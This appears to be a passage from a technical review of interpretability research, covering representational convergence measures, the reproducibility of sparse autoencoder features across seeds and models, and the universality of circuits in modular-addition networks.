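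### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis covers models with different designs and training data, not just different seeds of one model, and it even predicts convergence between image models and text models. As evidence, they reported similarity scores that rose with model capability.

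One of their measures checks whether two models agree about which inputs are close together. For each input x, let N(x) be its k nearest neighbours in the first model's activation space and N′(x) its k nearest neighbours in the second model's. Then:

neighbour overlap = average over x of |N(x) ∩ N′(x)| / k

Researchers compare an image model with a language model by using pictures with matching texts. The overlap is high if the pictures nearest to a photograph of a bridge match the texts nearest to the bridge's description.

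Gröger and colleagues identified two ways large models can look more similar than they are. The first is that when activations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even unrelated activations have a high CKA by chance. For two independent sets of Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction, linear CKA is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. The experiments behind the hypothesis used 1,024 inputs and models with between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input. At those extremes, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.89 for unrelated activations. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the chance level would usually be lower.

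Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a high score, while comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two models' inputs, so that a picture of a bridge might go with a description of a cat. They recalculated the highest score over all layer pairs after each shuffle, and used the results to set a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

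calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of image and language models, following the original experiments, and measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
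| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Only the trend in neighbour overlap did not weaken. Chance overlap among n inputs is also small, at k/(n − 1), or about 1% for the k = 10 neighbours that Gröger and colleagues used. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. The weakened trends in the other measures don't rule out global convergence, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

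*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that disregards distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree joins all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length.

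For example, suppose four inputs lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 2, 3 and 9 in another. The tree links each input to the next in both models, so the two trees agree completely even though every link differs in length. The nearest neighbour is the same for three of the four inputs. It differs for the second input, which is closer to the first in one model and closer to the third in the other.

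With the same kind of calibration, You and colleagues found that agreement on the tree, like agreement on neighbours, generally increased with model capability. The pattern held for image models and for video models compared with language models. Convergence therefore isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. They then gave each shared link or neighbour pair a weight that fell as its distances in the two models diverged:

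weight = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

D and D′ are the distances in the two models after adjusting for overall scale, and τ here sets the tolerance. Agreement weakened and its trend flattened as τ decreased, but smaller values of τ require nearly exact equality. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, but less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01, the middle setting. The results show that models don't reproduce each other's distances precisely, but there could still be considerable approximate agreement.

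These comparisons are good evidence that the data can produce shared structure in models with different architectures. An image model and a language model don't start from related weights, so a common starting point can't explain the overlap in their neighbours. That overlap is also unlikely to arise without training, because pixels and words have little in common on the surface. Two untrained image models, by contrast, could easily pass the shuffling test, since similar images tend to have similar activations even in random layers. Still, overlap in neighbours could reflect broad topics more than detailed features, and none of these scores identifies a feature or gives its direction.

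### A rotation between copies of a language model

McCann studied whether a direction found in one language model can be located in another copy trained from a different seed, using two kinds of model. The smaller has two layers and 104,448 parameters, and tracks how deeply brackets are nested and whether they match. The larger is Pythia-70m, which has about 71 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

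McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the residual stream of one copy and applied it to the activations of another. The measure of success was explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is a list of activations, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and h̄ is the average of h over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always returning the average gives 0. A negative value means the SAE does worse than always returning the average.

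Next, McCann used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that best maps the second copy's activations onto the first's, then applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. The table gives ranges across positions in each model. For the bracket models, the ranges are for copies that shared fixed input and output weights.

| | Bracket models | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | negative at every internal position | −2.11 to 0.75 |
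| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activations without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activations after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In the bracket models, rotation brought explained variance to within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on the model it was trained on. The abstract presents this as a general result, but the reported range for Pythia is wider. Rotation worked similarly well between bracket models that shared no weights, raising explained variance from between −1.53 and −0.58 to between 0.965 and 0.987.

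The recovery is real, but explained variance is a weak test of whether the features are the same. McCann also applied the bracket model's SAE to random Gaussian noise with the same averages and covariances as the activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the noise's variance. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well as long as they vary in the right directions by the right amounts. A rotation could match those directions and amounts without lining up features that respond to the same brackets or words.

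The correlations in the last two rows test this more directly by comparing how strongly each dictionary entry responds to the same text in two copies. The same SAE is used for both, so differences between dictionary seeds can't affect the result. Rotation raised these correlations considerably. In Pythia, the share of entries with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the position in the model. About half or more of the entries still fell short of 0.5, so McCann's description of the remainder as a small residual seems too generous for Pythia.

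### Does the rotation look random?

McCann goes further and claims that the rotation between two copies is uniformly random, as if someone had picked it from all possible rotations with equal probability. One piece of evidence is the distance between the rotation R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·tr(R)

The trace, tr(R), is the sum of the diagonal entries, and for a random rotation it is usually close to zero. The expected distance for Pythia is therefore about √(2 × 512), or 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. McCann also calculated the rotations' eigenvalues, which give the angles by which they turn different planes, and could not distinguish their distribution from that of random rotations.

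Neither test can rule out structure in general. For example, a reordering that moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front follows a single short rule, but it would look random by both measures. Its trace is zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly √(2d), and its eigenvalue angles are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann separately ruled out a simple reordering by showing that the nearest one was 29.6 away, about as far as for a random rotation, but other kinds of structure could remain.

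Most of the rotation could also look random even if a few important directions lined up. Procrustes alignment must choose a rotation for all 512 dimensions, including those in which the activations barely vary, and noise may determine the choice there. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post about the paper, McCann names uniform randomness as one of the two claims that most need scrutiny.

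The other is McCann's comparison of one layer of one Pythia copy after 3,000 and after 143,000 steps of the same training run. Moving the SAE between these checkpoints gave an explained variance of −0.86, which a rotation raised to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, compared with about 0 for rotations between seeds. At least in this case, the model's coordinates changed a good deal after step 3,000 but stayed partly recognisable.

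### Why the dictionaries already seemed to match

One result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy and, without applying any rotation, compared the dictionaries' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of entries had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. In the bracket models, 98% of entries had a counterpart above 0.5.

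A random rotation should have made such matches almost impossible. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Each of these Pythia dictionaries contains 4,096 directions, and if those were random, even the closest to a given direction would usually have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it.

McCann explains that the decoders, which contain the dictionary directions, align across copies, while the encoders take their input from a rotated space. This does not resolve the conflict, because each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations. If those activations are rotated, the decoder's directions should rotate with them.

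A shared starting point for the SAEs could explain the match. If McCann trained both SAEs from the same dictionary seed, entry 17 in one would begin in the same direction as entry 17 in the other. If training then moved the two directions only slightly, they would still be close at the end, whatever the language models had learned.

The small amount of data makes this more plausible. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in all. That is 16 tokens per dictionary entry, which may be too few to move many entries far from where they started.

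Dictionaries trained on the same model also overlap only partly. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, shared only 30% of their features. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, found 53% for two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, counting features as shared only if their encoder and decoder directions both had cosines above 0.7. These percentages aren't directly comparable with McCann's, because the dictionaries were larger and the definitions of a match differed. Still, it would be surprising if dictionaries for different models agreed much more closely than dictionaries for the same model.

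Neither McCann's paper nor the accompanying post states whether the SAEs shared an initialisation, so this explanation is unconfirmed. An easy check is whether most matches join entries with the same number, which would make a shared initialisation the likely cause. Retraining the SAEs with different dictionary seeds would be a stronger test. If the models represent the same features in rotated spaces, the retrained SAEs should match poorly before the rotation and better after it.

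The doubt applies more to the dictionaries' apparent match than to the rotation, which McCann calculated from activations without using any SAE. Even so, this is a single-author paper on small models, and McCann notes that nobody has tested the account on models with more than ten billion parameters. A rotation may not be possible between models of different sizes, because their residual streams can have different numbers of dimensions. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom McCann cites, used more general maps to move SAEs between language models of different sizes, which saved much of the compute needed to train SAEs for the larger models.

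### Similarity, meaning and behaviour

A high similarity score (CKA) can come mainly from activations that have little effect on the output. Suppose two language models each have a layer with two directions. The first has a variance of 100 and records a word's position in the text, in the same way in both models. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the output. It indicates whether the text is French in one model and whether the text is a question in the other. If those two properties are uncorrelated, the models behave differently, yet their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

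Conversely, if the models differed in the high-variance direction and agreed in the one that determines the output, CKA would be close to zero. Procrustes alignment also gives most weight to high-variance directions. Neighbour overlap has a similar weakness, since differences along those directions most affect which inputs are close together.

A high similarity score also doesn't show that a person could understand what the networks share. The distances between texts might be the same in two networks because both represent the same unfamiliar statistical pattern. The universal neurons in GPT-2 are more encouraging because most had clear interpretations, but they were a small minority of the network's neurons. The correlations only identified which neurons to examine, and researchers learned what those neurons meant by examining them individually.

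Model stitching comes closer to testing whether networks can use the same information. Researchers run the early layers of one network, pass the activations through a small connecting layer, and feed the result into the later layers of another network. If the combined network performs well, its later layers can use information from the first network's early layers. But researchers usually train the connecting layer, which may account for some of the success. Good performance also doesn't identify which features matter.

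Copies of McCann's bracket model trained from different seeds had nearly the same outputs, and a rotation largely aligned their activations. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and measured how much this harmed the model. These effects correlated only moderately between copies (0.52 to 0.69). A component that was important in one copy could therefore matter much less in another, even after McCann had matched their parts as well as possible.

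One could test directly for shared features by changing one model's activations along a direction, applying the rotated change to another model and comparing the effects on their outputs. McCann did part of this with three directions in Pythia, including one for positive and negative sentiment, but moved them between copies of the model without rotating them. The directions disturbed the second model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first's. McCann predicted that they would transfer better after rotation, but the post reports no result for this.

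## Whether individual features reappear in sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers compare individual features, which similarity scores for whole layers do not identify. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a candidate feature with its own direction and its own set of texts that activate it. If one dictionary has an entry for French text, a researcher can check whether another dictionary has one too.

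Researchers can test whether features reappear by training dictionaries with different seeds on one network, or by comparing dictionaries from several networks that were themselves trained with different seeds. Only the second method directly addresses whether disorder in a network's weights changes its features, but the best-known figures come from sparse autoencoders trained on a single network.

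### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers usually match dictionary entries by the cosine between their decoder directions, and they commonly count a pair as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is a convention, and two directions that meet it can be up to about 46 degrees apart.

The result can also depend on whether two entries may share a counterpart. The table gives invented cosines between three entries in dictionary A and three in dictionary B.

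| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Matching each entry in A to its nearest neighbour in B gives all three a match, because A1 and A2 can share B1. The one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity pairs A1 with B1, A3 with B2 and A2 with B3, which leaves A2 without a real match. The choice makes little difference in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical sets of matched features with both rules.

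A stricter test also compares the encoders, which determine when an entry is active. Paulo and Belrose pair the entries once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They call a feature shared only if the two pairings agree and both cosines reach 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this test alongside two looser measures, the average cosine with the nearest entry and the share of entries whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7.

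An average cosine is hard to interpret without the chance level, because a search through thousands of entries will always find one that is fairly close. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and about 0.34 in 128. An average of 0.35 would therefore be well above chance in 768 dimensions but almost exactly at chance in 128. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu derives the chance level from the statistics of random directions, with predictions within 0.03% of measured baselines.

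Random directions in spaces this wide almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so chance hardly affects the number of matches above that threshold. But shared initialisation can affect it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. Shared initialisation could also explain why McCann's dictionaries matched before any rotation. Trained controls can help. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), for example, includes five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones.

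### One network, several dictionaries

Early results suggested that the random seed used to train a dictionary makes little difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which more than 90% of features matched between dictionaries for GPT-2.

They found much less overlap in their own experiments. The two SAEs that shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 entries each. On Pythia-160m, two SAEs with 32,768 entries each shared 42%. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, so most entries had either a close counterpart in the other SAE or nothing similar.

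Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of entries without a counterpart in another SAE. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some entries would remain unmatched, at least with a realistic number of SAEs.

Many entries without a counterpart were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given this description, a language model was 86.5% accurate at picking out the texts that activated the entry. The entry paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up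 the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

They attribute the differences to the SAE's training, because its loss has many local optima. These optima resemble the many disordered configurations in premise 1, but they are configurations of the SAE's weights, not the language model's.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual entry comes back. They took one of their 96 SAEs for GPT-2 and looked for each of its entries in the other 95:

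reappearance rate of entry i = (number of other SAEs with a match for entry i) / 95

The mean was about 0.75, but few entries were close to it. The researchers call an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of entries were stable and about 10% were unstable.

Explanations of unstable features often referred to spelling, such as words starting with "Div". Explanations of stable features more often described phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

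The researchers then deleted entries from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, because unstable entries are active less than half as often. Deleting the unstable entries still damaged the reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than deleting the stable ones. These results are averages over ordinary text, so they could miss an entry that matters only in rare situations.

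### Different entries in the same subspace

An entry can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose four weak features lie in a four-dimensional subspace. One SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another uses these:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

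Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and span all four dimensions. But the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. A subspace calculated from one SAE's unstable entries also approximated the unstable entries of other SAEs well. But the subspace was large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%). A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in any subspace of that size, so part of the overlap is expected by chance.

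Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in directions spread across the whole space, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though they acknowledge it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

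### Why the percentages differ

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory that predicts both shared and unshared entries. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, of which only a few are active for any one text. Under some further conditions, they prove that an SAE with m entries and close to the lowest possible error recovers atomic feature i if:

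pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

Here pᵢ is the probability that feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features meet the condition. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features found in smaller dictionaries and add rarer features.

They tested the theory on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, unlike a residual stream, which has a separate list for each word or part of a word. For Gemini's embedding model, they trained a second SAE with a different seed at each of three sizes. The table shows their results alongside those from language models. For GPT-2, the figure is the mean reappearance rate, which equals the average share of entries with a match in another SAE.

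| Study and model | Dictionary entries | Entries active at once | Directions that must match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 512 | 32 | decoder | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 32 | decoder | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 64 | decoder | 54.5% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | decoder | about 75% |
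| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | not compared here | decoder and encoder | 30% |

The share falls as the Gemini dictionaries grow, but the number of matched entries rises from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. One would expect this if larger dictionaries keep the common features and fill the remaining space with rare ones that are harder to identify. Peng and colleagues also found that 72.6% of the directions in the original 4,096-entry dictionary had a counterpart in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. More common features were more likely to persist. The results fit the theory but don't prove that atomic features exist, and the comparison between seeds uses only one extra SAE per size.

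The three dictionaries in the Gemini comparison differ in more than size. The largest also allows 64 active entries instead of 32. All three trained for the same number of steps, so each entry got less training as the dictionary grew. With about two billion training examples, an average entry could be active up to 16 million times in the dictionary of 4,096 but only 4 million times in the dictionary of 32,768.

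Paulo and Belrose varied one factor at a time on Pythia-160m and found that dictionaries overlapped less when they had more entries or more active entries, and overlapped more when they were trained longer. Requiring the encoders to match as well, or raising the threshold for a match, can only lower the number of matches.

The SAE's design also matters. In the GPT-2 experiments, Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total activation, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each entry.

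| SAE type | Entries active at once | Explained variance | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

All four rows describe the same layer of the same model. Changing only the training method can nearly eliminate unstable entries, though the ReLU version reconstructs the activations less accurately. A single percentage therefore cannot measure how reproducible GPT-2's features are.

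### Good reconstructions before stable dictionaries

Researchers often stop training an SAE when its reconstruction error levels off. Liu found that this can be far too early if the dictionary is meant to be consistent across seeds. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' error levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data). Agreement between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached an average cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

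On one layer of Pythia-410M, sufficiently trained dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Comparing these ratios with 2.44 times requires knowing both the cosines and the chance levels, because chance is lower in a wider space. With 1,024 dimensions and, say, 10,000 entries, the chance level would be about 0.12, so 4.5 times chance would be a cosine of only 0.54.

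High agreement can also be temporary. When Liu reset entries that had stopped activating, the average cosine similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without resetting. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have greatly overestimated how reproducible the dictionary was.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar delay. With limited training, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance. More training made the dictionaries' decoder directions more similar, but similarity in when their entries were active and what they did lagged behind.

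Short training may therefore explain some of the disagreement in these studies, but not all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable entries fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should always report feature consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They measure consistency by pairing the entries of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the similarity of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs on language model activations scored about 0.80. On artificial data with known features, the score reliably indicated how well an SAE had recovered those features.

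Others have tried to make the dictionary more reproducible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* presents iSAE, a modified TopK SAE with lower reconstruction error and better stability than the standard version. A model is identifiable if the data determine its contents, so that every successful training run finds the same ones. iSAE's dictionaries come close to meeting a condition under which the data nearly determine which entries are active.

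Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a standard SAE. During that training, however, some entries drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions can still be useful for reconstruction.

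Consistency alone does not show that an SAE's dictionary reveals anything about the network, because an SAE that returned the same dictionary for any data would also be perfectly consistent.

### Dictionaries for different networks

Researchers can't directly compare directions between two networks, because one network's activations may be rotated relative to the other's. Instead, they often run both networks on the same texts and correlate how strongly the entries in their dictionaries are active.

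Peng and colleagues compared SAEs for the embedding models Gemini and Nemotron, which produce 3,072 and 4,096 numbers per text. Each SAE had 131,072 entries. On 89 million texts, about 11,000 entries (8%) had a counterpart in the other SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The search considered only the most promising pairs, so the true numbers could be higher. Shared features included trade tariffs and protectionism, comments in source code, and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

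These matches are evidence that some specific features recur in very different models. The low percentages are weaker evidence that the models' features differ, because SAEs trained on the same model also differ. Suppose two SAEs on one network match on 75% of their entries, and SAEs on two different networks match on 70%. Differences between the networks would then be needed to explain only five percentage points of the mismatch. Making this comparison for Gemini and Nemotron would require a second SAE of the same size on each model, compared with the first by the same measure.

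Gemini and Nemotron also differ in design and training data, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of the model seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures.

*PhysSAE* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the model seed from those of the dictionary seed. It studies small networks trained to solve the equations of physics, with several model seeds for each equation and three SAEs for each network. It interprets an average cosine of about 0.35 between dictionaries as evidence that different seeds found different but equally valid descriptions of one network. The measured localisation of causal effects was stable across model seeds, even where dictionary entries did not match across dictionary seeds. Some conclusions drawn from a dictionary can therefore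 be stable even when its entries are not, although localisation could be stable without the networks having the same features.

### Readable features in random transformers

Researchers often take readable features in a network as a sign that training built readable structure there. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by fitting SAEs to transformers with random weights.

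They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each of a model's weight matrices with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they randomised everything except the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

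For each of 100 entries sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of the texts that activated the entry. It then used that explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the entry. A useful explanation makes these judgements more accurate than guessing.

For Pythia-6.9b, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained model's, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's in many settings. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier been able to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

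The structure in a random transformer may come from the text. Every occurrence of "cat" starts with the same embedding, and a random network will usually turn it into similar activations each time. An SAE can assign a dictionary entry to those activations, and "the word cat" is a very good explanation of that entry. This also accounts for why the control fails, since the word has no consistent embedding there.

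The mathematics is simplest for a single matrix. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, x = Dz + e, where z lists which features are active. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + We

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list z is the same, so the output is still a sum of a few directions. Nonlinear layers are more complicated, but in toy experiments they seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

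This makes readable features much weaker evidence of structure learned in training. Suppose 80% of the entries from a trained network and 76% of those from a random network pass a test of readability. An entry from the trained network is then only 1.05 times as likely to pass as one from the random network, so passing provides almost no evidence about what training did.

The result also counts against the argument from disorder. The weights of these random transformers are as disordered as weights can be, since each is drawn independently and none is fitted to a task. If disordered weights made activations unreadable, the SAEs should have found no features that a person could name. They did find some, but these features may reflect the text more than how a network uses it.

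One reply is that trained and random models differ in a way the scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each dictionary entry's activation was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models, where entries mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, since the control also had a high spread but no meaningful features. In chess, where useful concepts are less closely tied to single inputs, Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

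Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary seeds on a random version of GPT-2. A much smaller share of features was stable than in the trained GPT-2, even though many still had readable explanations. In the trained model, a large share remained stable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Stability therefore revealed an effect of training that readability had missed. It is unclear why entries for single words would be so unstable in the random model, since the same words occur for every dictionary seed. The test also used GPT-2, whereas Heap and colleagues found that random and trained scores were most alike in much larger models.

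Comparisons between different networks need the same control, because two random transformers could both have an entry for "cat" with highly correlated activations. A shared entry for protectionism is probably less likely to arise without training than one for the name of a plant, but only a comparison with random models can confirm this.

Testing how features affect predictions avoids part of the problem. A random transformer predicts text very badly however its activations are changed, so none of its features can contribute much to correct predictions. In the trained GPT-2, deleting stable dictionary entries made predictions noticeably worse. This links those entries to something the model learned to do, which a readable explanation alone can't establish.

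## Whether the same circuits and algorithms reappear

Two networks can share a feature but use it differently. Researchers also study circuits, the connected components that carry out a computation, to explain how a network reaches its outputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues speculated that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for universality was anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers of different designs. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, one might detect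 fur and the other dogs' bodies. To establish universality, they wanted researchers to identify the same features over several layers of many models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model.

If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but Olah and colleagues thought researchers would have to focus on a few models that are particularly important to society.

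### Components, algorithms and families

"The same circuit" can mean several things. Two networks share components if the parts of one have counterparts in the other, with matching roles and connections. They share an algorithm if they carry out the same steps, even if different parts perform them. Their algorithms belong to the same family if the steps differ but follow one general strategy.

One experiment can support universality at one of these levels and count against it at another. The best-studied example is modular addition, a task from the grokking experiments. With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

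### Adding angles on a circle

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) credit Nanda and colleagues with the first detailed account of a network that does modular addition. The network, a small transformer, placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, much as someone adds hours on a clock face.

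With modulus p, the number a has an angle of 360° × k × a/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. Take p = 5 and k = 1. The number 3 is then at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

score(c) = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/p)

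The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other candidate. A frequency of 2 works just as well. It places 3 at 72° and 4 at 216°, which add up to 288°, again the position of 2. The table gives the scores for 3 + 4.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
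| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the next-best answer with either frequency alone. Adding the two frequencies' scores raises the gap to 2.5, because each frequency has a different next-best answer. This larger gap is one reason for networks to use several frequencies at once.

When the modulus is a prime number, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. With a modulus of 5, for example, frequency 2 puts the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, but adding angles still gives the right answers. The random seed therefore has to determine which frequencies a network uses. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on addition with a modulus of 113 from four seeds.

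| Seed | Frequencies the network used | Variance in the scores that the algorithm explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

Only one frequency, 56, appears in two networks. There are 56 possible frequencies, so if each network had chosen the same number of them at random, about 1.3 such coincidences would be expected on average. The networks use the same algorithm with mostly different frequencies, and those trained from seeds 1 and 4 have none in common.

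### The clock and the pizza

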